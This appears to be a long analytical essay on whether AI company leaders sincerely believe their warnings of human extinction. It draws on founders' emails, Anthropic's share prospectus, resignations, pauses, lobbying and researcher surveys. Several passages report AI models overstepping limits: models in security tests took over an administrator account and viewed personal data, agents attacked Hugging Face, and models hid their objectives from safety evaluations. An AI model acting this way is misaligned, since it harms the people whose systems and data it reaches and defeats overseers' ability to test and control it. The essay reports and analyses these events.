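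Critics on LessWrong, the Rationalists' best-known forum, later made similar points. One wrote that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", but that this is no reason to give them up. The critic would only ask speakers to say which method they mean. Another still found it useful to call reasoning from patterns "outside" and reasoning from mechanisms "inside", without assuming that either is better. Kokotajlo called the milder advice very sensible but stood by his original post.

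Garfinkel is right that a claim's strangeness can be a reason to doubt it, but how strong a reason depends on who makes the claim. People have seen enough absurd flyers to know roughly how often their claims are true, but they have no such experience with strange warnings signed by Hinton and the heads of three leading AI companies. Someone who cites Tetlock to dismiss those warnings as science fiction is relying on research that never tested that kind of judgement.

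### Judging the arguments oneself

Yudkowsky rejects epistemic modesty. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he argues that people should trust experts only where something rewards the experts for being right. An amateur can rarely beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a mispriced share can profit from it until the price corrects. But officials at the Bank of Japan would not have profited from choosing a better monetary policy. So Yudkowsky felt free to believe the economists who said the bank was keeping money too tight, and he thinks events after it loosened its policy in 2013 proved them right.

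Lewis objects to such arguments because a good explanation of why experts fail doesn't show that an amateur will do better, and citing a few famous successes leaves out the contrarians who were wrong. He thinks even the best contrarians are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. Yudkowsky also deferred a good deal in his example, since he chose between groups of economists rather than working out Japanese monetary policy alone.

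By Yudkowsky's own test, neither side of the AI debate deserves much trust about extinction, because nobody would be left to reward a correct prediction or penalize a company that had wrongly played down the risk.

Yudkowsky also thinks people should discuss an idea as though it had no author before they speculate about why anyone believes it. He and Soares apply this to the companies in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that whether chief executives want publicity has no bearing on how smart machines would behave. They beg readers to evaluate the argument itself, which is that AI will have its own drives and goals, that it will probably pursue ends nobody intended, and that a superintelligence would have a motive and the means to kill everyone. They add that, before OpenAI was founded,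 they told Altman and Musk that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an executive's greed does not make a machine any safer, though they concede that motives can reveal a little about how far to trust the executives. Besides making arguments, they appeal to deference by pointing out that whistleblowers, a Nobel laureate and hundreds of worried researchers have spoken up about the danger.

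A person's own judgement is least reliable when an argument contains a subtle error. Most people could not find the flaw in a clever design for a perpetual-motion machine, but they are right to doubt that it will run. Suppose a non-specialist finds the flaw in 20% of unsound arguments about AI and imagines one in 10% of sound arguments. They will see nothing wrong with 90% of the sound arguments and 80% of the unsound ones. Finding no flaw therefore has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or about 1.1, and should hardly change their estimate of whether the argument is sound, however convincing it feels. This applies to sceptics' arguments as well as to warnings. A specialist who found 80% of the flaws and also imagined one in 10% of sound arguments would get a ratio of 90/20, or 4.5.

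AI researchers disagree about extinction, so the reader can't fall back on a consensus as they can with physicists on perpetual motion. For hard cases, Lewis suggests that people use their own reasoning to work out which questions matter and how they fit together, but defer to others on the answers. A reader might ask whether companies will soon build superintelligence, whether they could control it, and whether it would kill everyone if they couldn't. Different people know the most about each of these. Even with excellent advice on all three, the reader could still go wrong by leaving out another important question, such as whether governments would step in first.

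### Independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

Kokotajlo recommends replacing "inside view" with other terms, including "independent impression", which means what a person would believe if they deferred to no one. The same person can also hold an all-things-considered belief, which takes account of what other people think. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues publicly for his own view of monetary policy but says that a dictator with his opinions should carry out the consensus policy. Sumner's work is still useful, because if every economist deferred to the others, nobody would discover where the consensus was wrong.

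Averaging people's opinions can mislead when some of them report a belief that already takes others' views into account as though it were their independent impression. Suppose Beatrice hears that Adam is 80% sure the tree is an oak, moves from 40% to 60% and tells everyone 60%. Charlie, who has looked at the tree himself, says 40%. Their independent impressions were 80%, 40% and 40%, which average 53%, but the figures they reported average 60%. Half of Beatrice's figure came from Adam, so his opinion makes up half of the average instead of a third.

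A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd whose members guessed a cow's weight one after another, each mixing their own observation with the average guess so far. The more they deferred to that average, the more slowly it approached the right answer. If everyone counts the average and their own observation equally, the first person's observation still makes up about 11% of the average after 100 guesses, compared with 1% if nobody defers.

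Colleagues at an AI company could mislead outsiders in the same way. Suppose one admired researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and nine colleagues would each say 2% on their own. Their independent impressions average 2.8%. If every colleague moves halfway towards the researcher and reports 6%, an outsider who averages all ten gets 6.4%. The average has more than doubled, although nobody has lied or learned anything new about AI. An admired researcher with an unusually low estimate could pull the average down just as easily.

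Lewis recommends that people usually publish their independent impressions and keep their all-things-considered beliefs for their own decisions. People who announce a p(doom) rarely say which of the two they are giving. Ball complained that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at 10%. It would also be useful to ask Hubinger what number he would have given before he heard his colleagues' figures.

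## Do the speakers believe it? Their words and conduct

It may be hard to find out what Hubinger thought before he had colleagues in AI safety, but the founders of the leading companies talked about AI's dangers before they had much to sell. Of the evidence that speakers believe their warnings, these early statements put the least at stake for the speaker, while a share prospectus or a resignation puts more. For each kind of evidence, it helps to imagine what a believer and a promoter would have done. The believer thinks the danger is real, while the promoter does not and warns for gain.

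### Warnings from before the companies

When Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog in February 2015, he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. He had no AI product to sell, so he had little reason to use the warning as advertising. He wrote that a superhuman machine would not have to be evil to kill everyone. It might pursue some other goal, and most goals could make use of resources that people need. He compared this to people washing their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to admit that such machines would be dangerous but assume that they were impossible or very far off.

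Altman did not stay disinterested for long. On 25 May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message opens the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The two men co-founded OpenAI that December, only months after Altman's warning. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) records that in June he told a conference audience that AI would most likely end the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". At the same event he said that in President Obama's place he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research.

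Musk backed his warnings with money. By August 2015 he had donated $10 million for research into the risks of AI, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). At the time, two of the main institutes in the field each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Musk could easily afford the gift, but someone using warnings as publicity would have had no reason to make it without an AI company to promote.

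In 2011, Shane Legg told a blogger who was emailing questions to researchers that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely human extinction was within a year or so of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. Legg had co-founded DeepMind the year before, but answering a blogger's questions would be an unlikely way to look for investors.

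Alexander argued that the leaders of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and traced Amodei's to a conversation with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a summary that lists several points on which Amodei was the calmer of the two (MIRI, 2014). Yudkowsky described an AI that is told to maximise smiling faces and covers the universe with them. Amodei found that kind of failure implausible. He also thought it should not be too hard to examine the inner workings of an AI that only answered questions.

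The summary supports part of Alexander's case. Amodei cared enough about AI safety to spend hours discussing it when he had nothing to gain, but he was not giving the warnings he gives today. By 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. He may have grown more worried because he had worked on much stronger models. But by then he had also acquired a large stake in an AI company, so the change alone doesn't show why his message became more alarming.

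### What the founders told each other

People who warn of extinction only for publicity might drop the subject in private, joke about it or discuss how well it sells, while believers would go on worrying. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit into a profit-making business made years of the founders' emails and notes public.

In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was "causing me extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news", as quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. In a 2017 email, included in Tech Emails' collection of court documents, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told Musk that he and Brockman shared the fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work. Sutskever was also trying to ensure that Musk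 could not become the dictator. Musk was furious, according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*, which describes almost everyone at OpenAI as obsessed with Hassabis.

The founders clearly believed that AI could become powerful enough to rule the world, and they were frightened. But these messages are mostly about the wrong person controlling it, whereas Hubinger fears that nobody will be able to. People who fear a rival's AI have a reason to build one first, but that reason is much weaker if they think any such AI would escape control.

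In September 2017, on a call about OpenAI's future structure, Sutskever suggested that its mission should be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI", where "ex risk" means existential risk, which includes human extinction. According to the notes of that call, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, Musk also said that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". He was discussing how to explain the move away from a nonprofit. A promoter might well say this, but so might a sincere person worried about their reputation.

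Private messages can also be sales pitches. When Altman wrote to Musk about beating Google, Musk already feared both AI and Google, and his money would help launch OpenAI. Each side in the lawsuit also had a reason to publicise the messages that suited it. OpenAI released its notes of the 2017 call in a post attacking Musk.

An account of a meeting inside OpenAI is better evidence, because the participants disagreed. In 2017 Amodei, then an employee, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as a policy adviser. Alexander quotes The New Yorker's report that Hedley showed executives a plan for avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race through a coalition of AI companies, which would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

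Hedley was describing the meeting years later, and Brockman might remember it differently. But if the account is right, Amodei was already promoting a plan much like his 2026 proposal in 2017, inside a company where it made him unpopular. The account also suggests that some of OpenAI's leaders worried more than others. It doesn't show whether Brockman had changed his mind by the time he co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits in November 2026.

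Anthropic's ordinary staff seemed worried long before they posted about extinction on X. The journalist Kevin Roose, who visited in 2023, compared himself to a food writer covering a new restaurant whose kitchen staff only wanted to talk about food poisoning. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the passage, in which Roose calls dread "a dominant theme" of the conversations. Staff who talk to a visiting reporter know that the public will hear what they say, so their remarks are weaker evidence of what they believe than a private email would be.

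### Which companies warn, and when

If predictions of doom attracted investors, we would expect every young AI company that needs money to make them. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion, and he still says he isn't worried, as he did at Meta.

Leaders of the older technology giants have mostly been calm as well. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. But Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 extinction statement, although his chief executive, Nadella, said he was not worried. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also said that year that humanity could lose control of the technology.

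A leader's earlier opinions seem to predict these statements better than the company's need for money does. LeCun was calm before he had a start-up to finance, and Musk was alarmed before he had an AI company. An observer would expect this pattern if most leaders, including the calm ones, meant what they said.

Altman is harder to fit into this pattern because his public tone has changed several times.

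| Date | What Altman said or did | What OpenAI was doing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | It did not exist yet |
| May 2023 | Signed the extinction statement | Growing fast after the launch of ChatGPT |
| November 2023 | Said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Arranging for employees to sell shares |
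| September 2024 | Published an essay on AI's future in which the only specific downside was disruption to jobs | Raising $6.6 billion |
| November 2026 | Wrote that he would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control | Preparing for a stock-market listing |

In September 2024, when Altman was asking investors for money, he talked less about extinction. This counts against the theory that the warnings are a pitch to investors, but it does not make Altman look more candid. He may have become less worried, or he may have stopped mentioning a worry that investors disliked. Amodei published an optimistic essay in October 2024, partly because he had a reputation as a "doomer", but in 2025 he still put the chance of disaster at 25%.

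OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their warnings again in June 2026, as they filed preliminary paperwork for initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report carried by The Star, Marcus said their talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to answer a public backlash against AI. On this theory, the companies want voters to see them as responsible, which would also reassure investors who fear a political reaction.

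### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. A company that used fear to attract investors would want its warnings of catastrophe to be prominent in this filing, but one that believed the warnings would also have to mention them, because investors can sue over false statements and serious omissions.

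Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. According to the full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the danger is greatest if people misuse such systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

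The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the section's 69,800 words with 50,400 for Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

The length of a company's risk section is a poor measure of what its directors fear. Quantinuum's is more than three times as long as Meta's, although Quantinuum makes quantum computers and hardly anyone expects those to end the world. Meta's is also much older, filed in 2012 when the company was called Facebook.

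Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is one reason why lawyers list so many dangers. People who buy the shares can sue over an important omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them, but they can't sue under Section 11 merely because a listed danger never arrived. The regulator discourages long lists only mildly, by requiring a short summary since 2020 when the risk section exceeds 15 pages. A company that believes its warnings and one that uses them as promotion might therefore publish much the same list if they hired the same lawyers.

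The wording of Anthropic's S-1 is more revealing. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The key sentence begins "Concerns have been raised", which would be true even if no director shared the concerns. Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the danger seriously, thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and played the danger down "quite a lot". Mills called the same document unusually candid, which it is compared with other companies' filings, but it is milder than what Amodei and Hubinger had written the month before.

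This mildness is evidence against the idea that Anthropic uses warnings of extinction to attract shareholders. Anthropic apparently thought candour could cost it money, since it warned that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation", a line Chakravorti (2026) highlights in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*.

A sceptic could conclude that if Anthropic speaks more softly when it can be sued for what it says, it may exaggerate the rest of the time. But lawyers prefer vague wording whatever their clients believe, and the format of a risk section makes catastrophe sound ordinary. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic describes each danger as something that could cost its shareholders money, but that is the purpose of a risk section.

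The threat of lawsuits makes the filing much more useful where it describes events that have already happened. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. One model found a password, took over an administrator's account, collected more login details, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

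Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company that invented such things to seem impressive would be taking a serious legal risk. An observer can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic has trouble controlling and testing its models, but not that its directors expect this to end in extinction.

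### Giving up shares

Coxon gave up shares when he resigned from Anthropic. New employees receive their first shares after six months, and he left after four. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Everyone who resigns gives up shares they have not yet earned, but his decision not to wait another two months was unusual. If his grant were worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, waiting would have earned him the first eighth, or $500,000.

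Coxon almost certainly believes what he wrote. If he had only wanted attention, he could have waited until November, collected the money and then resigned. He also accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which someone promoting the company would not have done. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised it even more harshly than Anthropic.

Coxon's resignation reveals less about what happens inside Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it start cutting corners.

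Daniel Kokotajlo faced a simpler choice when he left OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and refusing could cost him shares he had already earned, which Alexander values at $2 million. He refused. Coxon's loss came from leaving, which people do for many reasons. Kokotajlo was leaving anyway, and signing would only have taken away his freedom to speak against OpenAI, so he was willing to give up about $2 million to keep that freedom. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it, and he kept the shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

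Few of the people who warn have faced such a test. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, did so after years of work and presumably kept their shares. Most worried employees have not resigned. Hubinger may stay at Anthropic because he thinks he can do more for safety there, and he may be right. But that belief would also keep him in a well-paid job, so his staying is poor evidence of how worried he is.

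### Pauses, inspectors and a refusal

OpenAI has twice paused some of its most important work. In August 2026, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for doing well. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause in a November post called *Managing frontier AI risk*.

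Someone who believed the warnings would have paused in both cases, but so might someone who was only promoting the company, since another break-in could bring lawsuits and new regulation. Ordinary caution could also explain the pauses, as when a factory manager stops a production line after an accident. The pauses strongly suggest that at least some people at OpenAI take its models' behaviour seriously, but they were too short to show that its leaders would give up their position in the AI race for the sake of safety.

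Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work alongside its own staff. This is the first of three steps listed in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) and, according to Mowshowitz, the only one Anthropic will take by itself. A company that exaggerated the danger to promote itself should be nervous about this arrangement, because evaluators with an employee's access could discover the exaggeration. How much the promise proves will depend on who chooses the evaluators and whether they can publish what they find.

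Anthropic took its most expensive stand over a different danger, when it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and said customers might delay or cancel purchases.

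The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes lose business rather than abandon a principle. Someone who thinks the company's talk of safety is purely commercial has to explain why it didn't sign the contract. But the dispute concerns what people might do with AI, so it does not show that Anthropic's leaders expect to lose control of AI itself.

### Changed commitments

Anthropic has been less firm about its own safety rules. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would not build or release models beyond certain levels of ability until it had suitable safeguards. Employees told one critic that the policy "binds them to a mast", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the policy's history. But the policy only implied that Anthropic would pause, and from the start it let the company revise its commitments if other developers did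 not match them.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones. Within a week SaferAI, which grades companies on how they manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026, according to The Star, Anthropic went further and divided its rules into two lists: things it will refuse to do whatever its rivals do, and things it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't promise to avoid alone.

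*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* emphasizes that each change to Anthropic's policy came at a higher valuation. Anthropic's value has risen through most of its history, so this would be true of almost anything the company did. It is more troubling that the original policy was designed for the moment when models became dangerous, and Anthropic loosened it as its models grew more capable and that moment approached.

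Anthropic's revisions to its promises about slowing down can't show whether it believes its warnings. A company using the warnings as promotion would make such promises while they required little and drop them when they began to matter. But a company that believed the warnings might do the same, after concluding that rivals would not follow and that stopping alone would only put less careful companies in front. The revisions are still a good reason not to rely on any voluntary promise Anthropic makes about slowing down in future.

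### Lobbying in California

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, though it would have covered his AI company.

Anthropic asked for amendments, including one limiting the state's power to act before harm had occurred. After the legislature adopted many of them, Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it. The safety campaigner Mikhail Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, accuses Anthropic of lobbying against regulation and of telling officials little about existential risk in private. If officials confirmed the second charge, it would be serious evidence against the company's sincerity, because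 someone who believed the warnings should be most frank with the people who can act on them. Samin gives no examples there and invites readers to ask officials themselves.

In 2025 Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. On both bills it was more willing to accept rules than most of its competitors were, and it preferred rules that would not stop it from releasing a model.

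OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 does not fit either main theory well. Altman had signed the extinction statement the year before, so a company that shared his stated view should have supported a law against catastrophic harm, or at least proposed a better one. But a company that hoped to use fear to burden its rivals with regulation should have supported the law too. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government, and someone who believed the warnings could honestly think so. It may also have disliked rules that applied to itself, as most companies do.

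### Building what one fears

Many people find the warnings hard to believe because they think Amodei and Altman would stop building AI if they really thought it might kill everyone. In June 2026, both men's companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks, according to The Star. Musk registered his own AI company in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter calling for a pause.

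Anthropic's plans make the contradiction look worse. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company's business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Amodei fears that this same process could outrun human control. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $750 billion on computing power. Mills notes that some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, so slowing down would hurt the company financially.

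The companies reply that the danger would remain if they stopped, because somebody else would build the same thing. Suppose a founder thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if her company stays out of the race, and 18% if it joins and persuades the others to be more careful. She would join, even though she thinks her own product might help kill everyone. If she thought joining would instead make everybody hurry and raise the chance to 22%, she would stay out.

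A founder can therefore fear AI and still build it if she believes her company makes the race safer. That belief is convenient, since it lets her get rich with a clear conscience. Altman gave a version of the argument in his email to Musk before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent it later as an excuse. But he and Musk started OpenAI because they distrusted Google, and Amodei and his colleagues started Anthropic after falling out with OpenAI's leaders. Each time, the race gained a strong competitor. Perhaps Google would have been more reckless if left alone, but so far little supports the founders' confidence that they would make the race safer.

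Suppose that nine in ten promoters in Amodei's position would keep building AI, and that six in ten believers would too. The likelihood ratio is then 6/9, or about 0.67, and an observer who initially put the probability that he was sincere at 50% would lower it to 40%. Continued building is fairly weak evidence against belief, because believers who refuse to build AI, like Yudkowsky, do not run AI companies.

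David Sacks has challenged the companies more directly, saying they are free to slow down on their own if they are so worried. The companies answer that slowing down alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals, or to China. In June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for suspending work on the most advanced models, on the condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The Star reports that most people think this condition is almost impossible to meet soon. Coxon, who heard the same reasoning as an employee, told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

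Competition law gives the companies another reason not to slow down together. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his plan, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers called the leaders' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

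The lawsuit is a reason to be careful about joint limits, but Sacks is right that no competition law stops a company from slowing down alone. Refusing his challenge is poor evidence of insincerity, because a promoter would refuse it and so would a believer who feared the company in second place. But if a leading company accepted and gave up several months of progress while its rivals continued, that would be very hard to explain as marketing.

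### Founders, companies and researchers

The case for sincerity is strongest for individual researchers. Kokotajlo risked money he had already earned, and Coxon gave up money he could have had in two months. Hubinger has given up nothing so visible, but while his employer was preparing to sell shares, he publicly admitted that it had no plan for superintelligence, which few promoters would have welcomed.

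The founders' early statements make it very unlikely that they invented the danger to sell a product. Amodei's record is the most consistent, since he argued for cooperation between AI companies as an employee and again as a chief executive. Altman's record is the least consistent, so an observer should put little weight on how alarmed he sounds in a particular year. Old evidence is also a poor guide to how strongly any of them believes in the danger now, because someone who was frightened in 2015 may have grown used to the idea, especially if he has since made a fortune.

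Companies don't hold beliefs the way people do, so a more useful question is what they will do when safety is expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken limited precautions on their own, and have asked for the expensive ones only if everybody shares the cost. Employees who believe the warnings can't change that unless they have power over the decisions.

After Anthropic's listing, its founders will jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. Ordinary shareholders will therefore find it hard to force Anthropic to move faster than its founders think is safe.

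## Do people without a commercial stake agree?

University researchers, forecasters and government testers have no AI company to promote, so nobody can explain their views as advertising. Many take the danger seriously, though most put the chance of extinction below Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has surveyed people who publish in the leading AI conferences and journals, with 352 respondents in the first survey, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The newest results are in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Grace's team collected the answers in 2024 but published them in September 2026, so the respondents did not know about the attack on Hugging Face.

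Alexander reports that over half of them put the risk from AI of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or more. The median (middle) answer was therefore at least 10%. Alexander adds that most were academics with no company affiliation and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a median of 5% in both 2016 and 2022 for the chance that advanced AI turns out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) got responses from about 15% of the researchers they contacted, and asked about half of those respondents the extinction question in the wording that Alexander quotes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%.

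The mean was higher because a minority gave very large numbers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%. A journalist can therefore correctly report either that a typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% or that the average estimate is 16%.

### How the answers change with the question

In 2023 some respondents answered different versions of the extinction question. One version covered only the next 100 years, and the median answer was also 5%, with a mean of 14.4%, a figure that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats. Another asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%.

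That result is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could end humanity. Someone could also use it to design a plague. The chance of disaster through lost control can't be higher than the chance of disaster from AI in general, yet the median estimate for lost control was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so no one contradicted themselves. Perhaps mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

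The share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. All three extinction questions contained the words that Alexander quotes, so it is hard to tell whether researchers were more worried in 2024. The share has risen if his figure comes from the general question, but has changed little if it comes from the question about control, where just over half had already said 10% or more in 2023.

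AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the project's main finding holds despite these differences, since the median was at least 5% on all four questions it asked in 2023 about extinction or something close to it. That fairly answers the objection that the figure came from one badly worded question. But the median also stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, while AI went from beating champions at Go to writing essays and computer programs, and this is a reason to doubt the figure. Researchers who were updating on evidence should probably have raised or lowered their estimates, so many may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Another team that asked a similar question got a median of 2%.

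People are especially bad at estimating the probability of rare events. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than most people, but the experiment is a reason not to treat the difference between 5% and 2% as meaningful.

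Some critics object to asking researchers for a number at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) complain that asking for a number treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In June and July 2024, their team at University College London asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers by hand.

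Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Another 4% named problems of alignment and control. On a separate question, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

The same person could easily have given both these answers and the ones AI Impacts collected, even though the two sets of results look incompatible. A homeowner who thinks there is a 5% chance of losing the house in a flood may still say that the mortgage worries them most. The London survey shows that extinction is rarely at the front of researchers' minds, which usefully corrects the impression left by the September headlines. It can't show that they think the probability of extinction is low, because nobody asked them to estimate it.

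Both teams depended on volunteers. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and analysed answers from 4,260, about 4% of them. The results will exaggerate the worry if worried people are keener to answer surveys about AI, and understate it if they avoid such surveys. Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction, attendees answered a version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. Slightly different wording and a gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but people who attend such an event are also likely to have been worried already.

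Researchers' opinions may have shifted since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that view without expecting extinction, since unemployment and cyberattacks are also reasons to slow down.

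### Academics and company staff compared

Alexander cites a survey showing that a mostly academic group is worried. He gives no separate figure for AI company staff, so the survey doesn't establish his claim that they are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked at an AI company.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares the views of different groups. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

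| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers. If commercial interest were behind the alarm, industry staff should have been more worried than academics, but they were slightly less worried on the first and last statements. The comparison is weak, though, because Field's percentages imply that only about 14 people from industry and eight safety researchers answered the question about their work, and "industry" covers engineers at any company, not just those at OpenAI or Anthropic.

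The wide gap in opinion is between safety researchers and everybody else. Hubinger and Marks are safety researchers at Anthropic, so an observer who notices only their employer may think their opinion comes from working there, when it is common throughout their profession.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Some worked at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and others at universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford, which brings the study closer to comparing people with and without a commercial stake. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's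 abilities.

So the two groups may largely agree about which development is dangerous but disagree about how fast it will go. Company researchers might expect faster progress because they see unreleased models, or because people who expect it are more likely to join such companies. Seventeen of the 25 thought that companies or governments would increasingly keep their best systems for coding and research to themselves. If that happens, academics will have less of the evidence they need to check the companies' claims.

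### Does knowing more about safety make people worry more?

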